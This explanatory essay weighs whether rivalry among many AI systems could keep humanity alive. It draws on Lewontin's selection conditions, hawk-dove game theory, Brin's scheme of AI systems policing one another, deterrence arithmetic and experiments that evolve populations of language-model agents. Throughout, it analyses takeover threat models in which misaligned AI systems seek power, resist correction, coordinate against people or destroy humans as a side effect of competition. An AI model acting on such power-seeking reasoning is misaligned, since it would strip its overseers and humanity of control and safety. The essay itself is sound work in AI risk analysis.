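# Could competition among AI systems settle into a stable equilibrium in which humanity survives?

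## What the suggestion says and what it assumes

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will cause everyone's death. The usual argument for taking it seriously is about incentives, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives it at length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any aim, so a capable system that makes and carries out plans has a reason to seek them. If its aims also conflict with what people want (the field calls such a system misaligned), it has a reason to stop people from taking them away.

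Most work against this risk goes into alignment, which means giving AI systems aims that agree with what people want. This work has to succeed before AI systems gain power, because a system that already holds power can resist correction. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) traces the field's focus on technical fixes to a belief that nobody could restrain a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans, once it existed.

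Some people think humanity can do without this advance solution. They expect the future to contain many AI systems, each with reasons to keep the others from seizing everything. Through deterrence, trade or survival of the fittest, they argue, these systems will settle into a lasting arrangement in which humans survive, even if nobody has got the values of any particular system right.

The suggestion comes in several versions. The science-fiction writer David Brin (2026) wants a range of AI types wide enough that they check one another and prevent any monolith from forming. Thompson argues from economics that rival superintelligences living off human output would have to limit how much they took, because people could flee to one that took less. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren Millidge (2026) observes that human values came out of harsh evolutionary competition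 and asks what competition among AI systems might produce. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, start from a much older version by Samuel Butler, who supposed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they depend on people for their existence.

All of these have a modest form and a bold one. In the modest form, a balance among AI systems would be a useful second line of defence if alignment partly fails, and few people would dispute that. In the bold form, the balance replaces alignment. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues against one version of the bold form, the hope that exchange, subordination or law will keep relations good for humans whatever the AI cares about. The bold form is the one that needs examining, because only it would let humanity leave alignment unsolved.

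### Survival, influence and the number of rulers

Surviving is a low bar. A few thousand people in a reserve, with no say in anything, would clear it. The broader misfortune is disempowerment: humans permanently lose influence over their future, whether or not they die out. Carlsmith's argument ends there, and treats extinction as one route to it among several. (Carlsmith's worry is about disempowerment that nobody intended. Sharing power with AI systems might be the right choice in the end, if people made it knowingly.)

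Humanity could be disempowered without going extinct. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%, and about half of the people now living would be expected to die.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence step by step as AI displaces them, even if no one seizes power and no AI system plots anything. They say this could plausibly end in extinction, because people need substantial resources to flourish and would no longer be able to insist on having them. So an argument that humans would survive within a balance of AI powers addresses only extinction, and it is less secure if those humans have no influence left.

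A separate distinction is between a singleton and a multipolar outcome. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over the main features of its domain. In a multipolar outcome, several powerful AI systems or groups of them coexist and none controls the rest.

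Bostrom's term "singleton" would cover a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic with enormous variety inside it. Even a moral code could count, if every agent followed it and enforced it on the others. A thousand AI systems that act on one shared agreement therefore amount to a singleton, so counting systems is not enough to determine whether one exists.

If a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation, with no neighbour left to overtake it or accept its refugees. A world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to stop an arms race or an evolutionary trend that all of them would rather avoid. Neither arrangement by itself determines whether humans survive. A singleton could look after people well, and evenly matched AI systems could kill everyone as a by-product of their rivalry.

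### Natural selection in general

Talk of AI systems "evolving" towards a balance sounds like a metaphor. It need not be one. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of it:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
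2. Different rates of spread: some variants survive and reproduce more than others.
3. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in how well they do at this.

While all three conditions hold, the population changes. Lewontin stressed how minimal these conditions are. Traits can be inherited through genes or culture, and the members don't have to compete for anything scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the population.

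They also need not be alive. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on bare RNA molecules, which an enzyme copied with occasional mistakes. The original molecule and one mutant both doubled every minute under normal conditions. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant 2.0. At those rates, without any intention on the molecules' part, the ratio of mutants to originals grows by a factor of about forty thousand in an hour.

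AI systems look like candidates for evolution by selection. Lo and Zhao point out that lines of AI models multiply when companies deploy them or train new models on their outputs, that training makes them differ, and that they compete for computing resources, capital and attention. Dan Hendrycks argues from Lewontin's conditions that selection will favour AI systems that disregard humans. But the conditions alone don't determine what selection will favour or who does the selecting, since dogs, which people breed, meet them as fully as wolves do.

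Selection also does not always end with one variant taking over. In the fungus *Aspergillus*, another of Lewontin's cases, a defective particle multiplies faster than the normal one inside the cell, but a fungus that carries only defective particles dies. The two pressures offset each other, so the mixture persists. People who hope for a balance among AI systems are hoping for an equilibrium of this general kind, and it matters what sort of stability that equilibrium has.

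### Two meanings of "equilibrium"

Game theorists usually use "equilibrium" to mean a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Biologists want a stronger condition, that the population returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance. A toy game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows the difference. Two players each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, and 1 otherwise. A population in which everyone plays B is at a Nash equilibrium, since a single player who switches to A still gets 1. But nothing removes the switcher, and once there are two A players and they meet, they get 2 each and A takes over the population.

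John Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced the stronger notion to a wide readership under the name "evolutionarily stable strategy". Roughly, it is a strategy that no rare mutant can beat once most of the population has adopted it. For the exact version, write E(X, Y) for what strategy X earns against strategy Y. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M, one of these holds:

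- E(S, S) > E(M, S), so that mutants do worse against the residents than the residents do against each other; or
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M), so that mutants break even at first but lose out once they start meeting one another.

Some games have no such strategy at all. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. So there is no general theorem that competition must settle down.

Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know why animals with deadly weapons so often hold back. Males of many snake species, for example, wrestle each other without using their fangs. The accepted explanation was that restraint benefits the species, but they looked for a way it could benefit the individual. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies. In a population of "Hawks", which always attack, a Hawk lost an average of 19.5 points per contest, while a timid "Mouse" gained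 19.5. No strategy did better than "Retaliators", which fight with restraint unless the opponent uses its weapons, in a population made up of Retaliators.

That result is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes for a balance among AI systems, because restraint emerged from self-interest alone. But it depended on the settings, in which a dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing serious injury. According to the paper, if that chance is raised to 90%, striking first becomes advantageous and Hawk becomes the stable strategy. Researchers later found a second stable state for the same five strategies, a mixture of Hawks and "Bullies". Bullies attack but back down if the opponent hits back. Which of the two states a population ends up in depends on where it began.

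### Hawks and doves

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller game with only two strategies, hawk and dove. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analyses its general form; here the prize is worth 2 and an injury is worth −4. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A dove displays but retreats if attacked. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, an average of −1. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize, an average of 1.

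| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 1 |

A population of only doves cannot last, because a single hawk among them earns 2 while they earn 1. A population of only hawks cannot last either, because they lose 1 while a single dove among them earns 0. Let p be the share of hawks. A hawk then earns 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p, and the two are equal when p is one half. In general, the stable share of hawks is the prize divided by the cost of injury. If hawks rise to 60%, they earn 0.2 against the doves' 0.4, and their share falls. If they drop to 40%, they earn 0.8 against 0.6, and their share rises. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's success depends on how common it is.

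The half-and-half mix also passes the formal test. Every strategy earns 0.5 against it, so the result depends on the second condition, that the mix earns more against a mutant than mutants earn against each other. If mutants play hawk with probability q, the mix earns 2(½ − q)² more, which is positive for every q other than one half.

So the population settles with everyone averaging 0.5. They would all do better if everyone were a dove, averaging 1, but selection leads away from that. An arrangement's stability therefore doesn't show that it is good, even for those who take part in it.

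If an injury lowers a contestant's payoff by 20 instead of 4, the stable share of hawks drops to a tenth and the average payoff rises to 0.9. Maynard Smith and Parker also show that a convention can prevent the fighting. If the contestants can tell which of them arrived first, the rule "fight if you were first, retreat if you were second" is stable, nobody gets hurt, and the average returns to 1. Respect for property might work like this. But when one side is plainly stronger, they expect a convention to evolve in which the stronger side persists and the weaker gives way. That is less encouraging for humans who share a world with much stronger AI systems.

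The game also leaves out bystanders. When two deer fight over a meadow, the payoff table covers only the deer, and its numbers are the same whether or not mice live there. If AI systems compete for land, energy or metal that people also need, the same mix of strategies can be stable whether eight billion people survive or none do.

We can learn about humans from a model only if it includes them, as ecological models of coexistence include a second species. Including them still does not guarantee a good outcome. In Mohseni's bargaining model, humans are a full party to the deal, but they are guaranteed only what they would get if bargaining failed, which can be less than they had before AI existed.

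### What has to be true

Four assumptions must hold for a balance among AI systems to keep humanity alive. The main views come first, in their holders' own terms, followed by tests of these assumptions.

1. **Several AI systems of similar power exist, and go on existing.** Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton eventually forms, and one route to it is a technological lead that nobody else can close. Thompson argues that even a lone superintelligence would keep productive humans alive if it were patient enough, but that is a claim about a prudent monopolist and owes nothing to competition.

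2. **These systems neither combine against humans nor make arrangements among themselves that leave humans out.** Carlsmith raises the possibility that misaligned systems with fairly different objectives coordinate in opposition to people. Exclusion could be quieter than that. Bostrom's self-enforcing code, under which agents favour others who follow it, would bring order to a world of AI systems without necessarily extending its protection to people.

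3. **Either some concern for humans survives selection, or humans stay useful enough to keep.** Concern might be cheap. The Redwood Research notes estimate that keeping people alive would probably cost an AI in full control well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. They make an exception for AI systems locked in an industrial race, where the same care could cost any one of them a substantial fraction of its resources. Usefulness has its own difficulty, which Lo and Zhao identify: if one line of AI systems helps humans and every line benefits from thriving humans, the helper pays a cost that its competitors avoid. And usefulness may run out. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, regards the end of human work and the end of humans as basically one issue.

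4. **Humanity lives through the period before the balance forms.** An equilibrium describes where a population comes to rest, and hawks and doves get there by way of a great many injuries. The Redwood Research notes warn that failed grabs for power could kill many people, and that the more rogue systems there are, the likelier it is that one of them stands to gain from something like a pandemic.

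## The view that rival AI systems would hold each other in check

David Brin has argued for more than fifteen years that AI systems should police one another. He makes the case most fully in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). For most of history, he says, kings and other powerful people preyed on weaker ones, and sermons and legal codes did little to stop them because clever predators found ways around the rules. He argues that dividing the powerful and setting them against each other worked, though imperfectly. Lawyers, for example, are paid to find holes in each other's cases, and scientists can make a reputation by exposing a colleague's mistake. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. His essay *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, written around 2017, names five arenas where it operates: markets, democracy, science, courts and sports.

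Applied to AI, the argument is that systems will soon act too fast for people to follow, so human inspectors will miss their cheating. Other AI systems could catch it, because they work at the same speed. People should therefore set them up as rivals and reward them for reporting one another. The reward Brin suggests for stopping a misdeed is more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources. Nobody would need to list the forbidden acts in advance, since the rivals could report whatever people turn out to dislike.

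Using AI systems to check each other is attractive because it might keep working as AI improves. AI watchers can improve along with the systems they watch, while human regulators fall further behind each year. Brin ends the essay by saying he doesn't know whether his method will work, only that nothing else possibly can.

### Separate, registered and roughly equal

Rewards and punishments need a recipient, so they are hard to apply to a program that can copy itself onto ten thousand machines and merge again the next day. Brin thinks people usually picture AI as the property of a few giant companies and states, as a blob that spreads copies everywhere, or as one global mind, and that none of these offers a solution. He wants people to give AI systems incentives to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength.

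Each AI system would need an identity that others could check. Brin expects AI systems to forge any identity that consists only of a code, and he doubts that even a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to resist tampering, would withstand systems that understand the mathematics better than its designers. So he proposes that every powerful system keep what he calls a Soul Kernel in one particular piece of hardware, though it could do most of its work elsewhere. A customer or a rival could query that hardware to confirm who was acting, much as they might check a driving licence. Weaker systems would need a registered one to vouch for them.

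Brin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, would enforce all this through a boycott, in which people, institutions and well-behaved AI systems would refuse to do business with any system that failed to verify itself. He compares this to the way we demand identification from humans who want our trust. He prefers a boycott to relying on legislation because it can spread faster than parliaments act and doesn't require every country to agree.

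A boycott works only while an AI system needs something from the boycotters. A system that owned its own power stations and chip factories could ignore a boycott. Registration also does not prove that systems are rivals, because a register would list two kernels in two buildings as rivals even if they belonged to copies of the same model with the same aims.

Brin himself raises a version of this difficulty in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a restatement he posted on 31 January. He writes that AI systems will easily understand the idea of splitting into independent units, since they can do it any time they wish, but that they might find it hard to stay split so that the units "truly and sincerely compete". The doubt is serious because everything else in the scheme depends on sincere rivalry.

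Brin also addresses part of the restatement to future AI systems, which he expects to read it. He tells them that societies with dispersed power have been more inventive than every hierarchy. He suggests that the cosmos may seem empty because most civilisations settled into rule from the top and stagnated, in which case new rulers would be wise to try something else. He wants AI systems to include humans as well, to whatever extent humans are capable. But an AI society could have markets, courts and science with no human members. An AI persuaded that open competition is fruitful therefore has a reason to keep other AI systems around, but it has a reason to keep people only if they contribute.

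### Competition with a referee

This view calls for regulated competition, not for letting AI systems evolve freely. Brin says in the same post that every competitive system quickly fails without regulations, and that some entity has to create them. He hopes that AI systems will set up an overseer that does no more than supervise the competition. Courts are useful because a lawyer who bribes the judge risks prison, whereas unregulated selection has no such rule to stop a variant from spreading by poisoning its neighbours.

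In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a world around 2050 in which fully automated companies do all the work and their taxes support an idle humanity. Only humans can vote, and the companies have human law built into their basic motivations. "Police" clauses make lawful companies act together against an outlaw, either by refusing it services or by using force. Antitrust clauses make a company that grows too large divide into competitors.

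Those rules apply on Earth, but Moravec expects machines farther out in the solar system to leave human law behind and compete without limits. Any machine that falls behind its neighbours there is likely to be consumed for its matter and energy. He expects that the same may routinely happen to people who convert themselves into machines and set out too late. In his forecast, human comfort depends on law restraining the competition.

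Elon University keeps a record of a 1995 interview in which the writer Charles Platt told Moravec that a second set of rules, made to catch machines that break the first, still seemed fundamentally unstable. Moravec agreed, and said that everything would depend on how people crafted the machines and their laws.

Readers of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, pressed Brin on the same point in *Friendlier AI through politics*, a thread from about 2009. Brin had described a great diversity of "mega minds" competing politely under civil rules. One reader answered that AI systems which never use force on each other are already friendly, so somebody must have solved much of the problem before the competition starts. Another reader asked what political system could make squabbling AI systems safer than one carefully built AI. Someone replied "None" and compared the idea to outwalking a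 jet plane.

The answer "None" came with no argument. The objection about force is stronger, but it isn't decisive. Courts can work even when litigants are willing to use force, as long as the state is stronger than any of them. The difficulty with rival AI systems is that people can fill the state's role only while they, or AI systems loyal to them, are the strongest party. After that, the rivals have to enforce the rules on each other, and the rules hold only as far as the rivals benefit from enforcing them.

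### A balance without a referee

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation by Wu (2022), is about that later situation, in which AI systems hold the power. Wu counts it as competition only if the systems have different goals, each has only partial power over the world, and none can destroy or control another. Wu argues at some length that a decisive lead for one system can be avoided, but the claims about human safety assume this balance.

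In Wu's worst case, AI systems stop obeying human law, enslave people until they no longer need them, and then eliminate any who get in the way. A single ruling AI could do this on a whim. If there were several, Wu thinks an attempt at extermination would probably fail, because some rival would calculate that the end of humanity would benefit the attacker more than itself, and would interfere. The systems might also be too busy with each other to bother with people, as in a Chinese proverb Wu cites, in which a fisherman profits from a fight between a snipe and a clam.

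In Wu's more hopeful scenarios, AI systems and humans could agree in advance on limits to any one system's power, and the other systems would punish or even eliminate a violator. If only some AI systems supported human interests, people could join forces with those against the rest. Wu admits that people might still end up miserable, but argues that having a choice is better than having none.

The blocking argument does give a selfish AI system a reason to defend people, as the bold form of the balance requires, but only when an attack on them would put a rival ahead. Suppose there are five systems, and removing humans would free resources worth 10. If one system would take all 10, the other four have reason to object. If each would get 2, none falls behind and that reason disappears. The proverb has a similar weakness, because the fisherman profits by being stronger than both animals, and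 humans may not be stronger than the AI systems.

Wu's premise also needs careful reading, because if the other systems can eliminate a violator, then a coalition can destroy some AI systems even if a single rival cannot. A group with that much power over one of its members has at least as much power over people.

### How often do the strong destroy the weak?

Another argument is that there might be few attacks to deter. In an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals mostly reach arrangements short of catastrophe, and that humans and misaligned AI probably would too. Brennan-Marquez draws three kinds of evidence from nature and human history.

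- **Mutualism**, in which both sides gain. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, although the young are easy prey. The likely explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys' presence helps the wolves catch rodents. Humans could wipe out bees but have every reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops.
- **Avoidance**, in which fighting costs more than keeping clear. Swimmers move away from jellyfish. Criminal gangs often find new markets cheaper than a war of annihilation.
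- **Indifference**, in which the stronger side pays no attention. Humans give hardly a thought to most plankton.

On this view, greater capability doesn't change how likely an AI is to destroy people rather than avoid them or cooperate with them, since it could make all three easier. It might even help cooperation most, because the main thing that has stopped humans from employing ants, for example, is that the two cannot talk. Seeing no reason to think that capability favours destruction over the alternatives, Brennan-Marquez expects the historical pattern to continue.

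The essay is a useful argument against the idea that conflicting goals lead straight to a war of extermination, but it has problems as a forecast. A count of relationships among living species leaves out the species that such relationships drove to extinction. Brennan-Marquez also concedes that human indifference has devastated many rainforest plants and animals, and that an AI with certain goals could ravage humanity in the same way. Rainforest species fared worse than plankton because humans wanted the places where they lived, and a fast-growing AI economy would probably want the places where humans live.

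The claim about capability doesn't hold in general either. Suppose an AI would use 100 units of resources to destroy a group, mostly because the group fights back, and would gain land worth 20 units. It does better to leave the group alone. If the AI becomes a hundred times more capable at fighting, destroying the group takes only 1 unit, while the land is still worth 20, or more if the AI has found better uses for it. The AI now does better to destroy the group. Greater capability reduces the resources needed to overcome resistance much more reliably than it reduces the value of what the weaker side holds.

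Even the good outcomes can be harsh. Brennan-Marquez counts the relation between humans and mosquitoes as non-catastrophic because mosquitoes survive as a class, even though people kill enormous numbers of them. In a similar equilibrium between AI systems and humans, humanity would survive but have very little else guaranteed.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

If an AI system would gain by removing people, its rivals have to make the attempt not worth the risk. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes a natural first way to calculate the gain, which is to take the value of what humans own and subtract both the cost of stealing it and the value of what humans would have produced with it. If the property is worth 16 to the AI, stealing it costs 4, and the lost production would have been worth 2 to the AI, the AI gains 10 by attacking.

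If an attacker would gain 10 from an attack but lose 30 if the other systems punished it, and the chance of punishment is p, its average net gain is 10 − 30p. The attack is therefore worthwhile only when p is less than one-third. More generally, an attack is worthwhile when the chance of punishment is less than the gain divided by the penalty.

| Gain from the attack | Cost of being punished | The attack pays if the chance of punishment is below |
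|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 30 | 33% |
| 25 | 30 | 83% |
| 40 | 30 | (it always pays) |

This assumes that the attacker keeps its 10 even when the others punish it. If they also take back the gain, the attack is worth 10(1 − p) − 30p, and the threshold drops to one-quarter. A modest chance of retaliation can therefore restrain even an AI that cares nothing for people, which is the deterrence argument's main strength. Several small chances may also add up to a sufficient one. If five rivals each have an independent 8% chance of punishing the attacker, the probability that at least one does so is about 34%, just enough to deter the attack in the original case. If all five run on the same model and decide alike, the probability is only 8%, and the attacker can expect a large net gain.

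But an attacker is punished only if somebody notices the attack and then acts on it. Brin's point about speed bears on noticing. Suppose AI watchers catch 90% of attacks, but someone responds to only 30% of those caught. The overall chance of punishment is then 27%, and an attack still gains 1.9 on average. Perfect detection would raise the chance to 30% and still leave an average gain of 1, so better detection alone can't deter attacks when watchers so rarely care enough to respond.

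Deterrence fails in some cases. A system that expects its rivals to dismantle it anyway has little left to lose. If it already faces a loss of 25 out of the 30, the threat adds only 5, which cannot outweigh a gain of 10. Deterrence works by influencing choices, so it also does not stop a system from making the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of work that no rival considers an attack.

### Who would do the punishing?

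Punishing a powerful AI system takes a lot of resources and is perhaps dangerous. Suppose one system attacks others, and punishing it would take 5 units of resources. A selfish rival will spend that much only if it would otherwise lose more than 5. If five rivals would each lose 4 units from a successful attack, they would lose 20 together, so as a group they would benefit if one of them stepped in. But no single rival will spend 5 to save 4. Brin's rewards address this problem. A reward of 2 raises the benefit of stepping in to 6, so a rival acts. However, the reward has to come from somebody who still controls resources that AI systems want, and a rival strong enough to take those resources may do so instead of accepting the reward.

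Once the humans are dead, retaliating against the attacker lowers a rival's payoff by 5 and brings nobody back. A purely selfish rival would not retaliate, and an attacker can foresee that. So the threat of retaliation is credible only if harm to humans also harms the rivals in some lasting way, or if the rivals care about humans for their own sake.

The economist Robin Hanson suggests how harm to humans could also threaten AIs. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares humans in a robot future to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they need the locals to respect property, whatever else the locals value. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they apply to people, humans could live well on their savings. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* argues that the strong already spare the weak because they fear the consequences of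 violating the peace. On this account, an AI that robs humans threatens every owner of property, so the other owners have reason to stop it.

That depends on it being hard to remove the law's protection from humans alone. Slave-owning societies enforced contracts and property rights among the free while denying them to everyone else, so a legal system can be strict and still exclude a group. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson advises making such a line hard to draw by having people and robots live intermingled under the same or similar institutions, so that many alliances of shared interest include both. Peter Salib, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2025), would go further and give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. These rights would give AI systems more to lose, and he argues that they would make the systems less likely to attack humanity.

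Brin's essay from around 2017 also suggests that rival AI systems might want humans as allies, since people could still have resources and capabilities that tip the balance between closely matched competitors. He grants that this "sounds iffy", partly because people would fall for tricks and would need friendly AI systems to warn them. The argument also stops working if AI systems become far more powerful than humans, because an ally who adds a thousandth to a system's strength is rarely worth a fight.

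The other possibility is that some of the rivals care about humans. The futurist Michael Anissimov objected to Brin early on that a huge range of possible minds would not care about being invited to join a society, because the motives that make humans respond evolved over millions of years of group life and won't appear in an AI without intense work. A post from the Foresight Institute granted this but replied that nobody was counting on gratitude, because the advantages of belonging to civilisation would be so great that AI systems would have no other rational choice. Even if the advantages are that great, a civilisation of AI systems might not make the safety of humans a condition of membership.

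If rivals punish because they care about people, somebody has already succeeded in aligning at least some of them. This is easier than aligning every system, since in the example the caring systems only need to be numerous and strong enough to push the chance of punishment above one-third. But this more modest form of the argument still depends on alignment. The caring systems also face the difficulty that Lo and Zhao identify, because each time one of them gives up 5 to defend people, its competitors keep their 5.

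## The view that competition itself produces cooperation and familiar values

Competition might gradually eliminate any concern for people that puts AI systems at a disadvantage when they act on it. In the extreme form of this fear, which Millidge finds in Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, AI systems copy themselves so quickly that they compete intensely for resources, and eventually the only survivors care about nothing except spreading. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, published the following month, Millidge asked whether competition in nature has this result. He argued that competition made humans kind and might do something similar for AI systems.

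### Why one organism does not take over everything

The ocean holds an enormous variety of plankton, even though plankton face about as much competition as any living thing. They drift in much the same water and live off the same sunlight, so one might expect a single best plankton to have replaced the rest.

Millidge gives four reasons. More of any one ability brings less and less extra advantage. Energy is limited, so an organism that uses more on armour has less for growth and cannot be best at everything. Each new species creates openings for others, such as parasites that live on it. And when one species is very successful, every other species gains by getting better at countering it. This last reason is frequency-dependent selection, which also kept the hawks and doves mixed. Millidge compares it to coalition politics, in which everyone bands together against whoever is about to take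 over.

This effect preserves a weaker design only if being common can slow growth by more than the gap between the two designs' growth rates. Suppose that, without attacks, AI design A would grow by 10% a year and design B by 6%, a gap of 4 percentage points. Attackers concentrate on whichever design is common, which reduces each design's growth by up to 8 points, in proportion to its share of the population. A then settles at three-quarters of the population, where both designs grow by 4%. If the maximum reduction is only 3 points, B's share shrinks toward zero, because A still grows by about 7% when it makes up nearly the whole population, faster than B's 6%.

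This is a good reason to expect many kinds of AI system, but a much weaker reason to expect humans to compete successfully with them. If AI systems can double their numbers in a year and people need a generation, attackers would have to slow the AI systems' growth enormously for people to keep up.

### How competition could produce kindness

Competitors can be varied without being kind, as plankton are. But humans also came out of harsh competition, and Millidge thinks people forget this when they treat human values as an arbitrary list that somebody must write into a machine. If a few people form a group while everyone else fights alone, the group beats each of the loners. Its members then benefit from whatever holds the group together. Affection makes them help each other, anger makes them punish cheats, and even envy is useful because it turns them against anyone who is gaining too much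 power over the rest.

Many other mammals have similar drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. Human culture then built on these drives with ideas such as justice, duty and charity. Millidge sees liberalism as another of these ideas. It let people with different beliefs trade instead of fighting, and in the 18th and 19th centuries the societies that adopted it outcompeted most others. A society of AI systems might invent something like it for the same reasons. Today's AI systems also start closer to these values, because they learn from human writing, which is full of them.

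One reader of the talk replied that evolution could have solved the same problems in several ways. Another clever, tool-using, social animal might have had instincts very different from ours. Competition may well favour *some* way of holding groups together without favouring the human way.

### Six conditions

Cooperation does not evolve everywhere. Millidge lists six conditions behind the human case and considers whether AI systems would meet them.

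1. **Roughly equal power.** Weaker parties can restrain a stronger one only if their coalition outweighs it. The gaps between AI systems might grow too large for this, although a system that is stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all of them together.
2. **Gains from trade.** Cooperation pays when both sides can come out ahead. People want many different things at different times, so they can usually find something to exchange. An AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers have less to offer each other.
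3. **Policing of cheats.** Much of human morality deters lying and cheating. AI systems might read each other's internal workings so well that nobody could cheat. Cooperation would then flourish, but the values that exist to deter cheating would lose their purpose.
4. **Memory and reputation.** Agents need to meet repeatedly and remember how the others behaved. AI systems should do well here, since they need never forget an old betrayal.
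5. **Communication.** Large alliances need diplomacy. AI systems could pass their internal states to each other directly, where people have to squeeze their thoughts into speech.
6. **Limited computation.** The rule "do not steal" saves people from working out, each time, whether they would get away with it. An AI that could always do the calculation would not need the rule. It might still cooperate, but only while the calculation came out that way.

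The abilities that help AI systems communicate and trust each other could also undermine the first condition. A pharaoh who wanted a larger empire had to appoint generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. Millidge thinks problems like these stopped early empires from growing into a world government. An AI could send a copy of itself instead of a general, and several AI systems could merge into one. He considers it quite possible that merging always ends in a singleton, and he does not expect the world to leave that state once it gets there.

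Distance might limit how closely AI systems can cooperate, since signals take minutes to cross a mind built around a star, and a probe sent to another star would have years to drift from its maker's aims. But on Earth, very successful cooperation among AI systems could eliminate the separate powers that were supposed to check each other.

The reasoning behind memory and reputation comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single game, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

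Now suppose that after every round there is a chance w of another round, and that the opponent plays "tit-for-tat", cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Constant cooperation earns 3/(1 − w) on average, while constant defection earns 5 + w/(1 − w), so cooperation does better if w is above one-half. Constant cooperation also does better than alternating between defecting and cooperating if w is above two-thirds. So even a selfish AI has reason to cooperate with those it will meet again, provided they can retaliate.

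### Evolution experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to test parts of this argument on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They have populations of AI agents play games for points, let the high scorers spread, and see which behaviour takes over. In an early experiment from 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes used a game about giving to others. Cooperation grew over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but shrank among those built on GPT-4o, according to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026).

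Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models on the prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three styles of instruction, giving twelve sets. The strategies played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. Simulated populations of twelve agents then evolved, with high scorers spreading faster, until one attitude took over. Without selection, each attitude's chance of winning would equal its starting share. The table gives the lowest and highest rates at which aggression won across the twelve sets.

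| Aggressive agents at the start | Aggression wins, no errors | Aggression wins, 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 (33% by chance) | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 (67% by chance) | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggressive strategies always won less often than chance would predict, even when aggressive agents started as the majority. Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve sets that started evenly mixed. In four of those ten, cooperative strategies led neutral ones by only a point or two, but the neutral strategies cooperated almost as much. Errors helped aggressive strategies in every set, probably because strategies that punish defection also punish accidental defections.

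Two players who meet 1,000 times can retaliate repeatedly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the opportunity to retaliate. It simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played in groups of 4 or 64. The assistants were anonymous, could not communicate, and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. After each generation, users tended to copy the model and attitude (selfish or public-spirited) of higher earners. In the larger groups, selfish assistants took over and the results were poor for everyone.

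One of their games shows why group size matters. Each player either keeps 1 point or puts it into a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes, everyone gets 2 points. But a contributor gets back only half of its own point in a group of 4, and about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. In the larger group, giving is almost a pure loss for the giver, and nobody can single out a free-rider to punish.

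The size of the whole population matters too, but in the opposite direction. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to build a shared fund of 120 units. If they fell short, a catastrophe might destroy everyone's savings. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the researchers picked models at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, at least when the risk was moderate or high.

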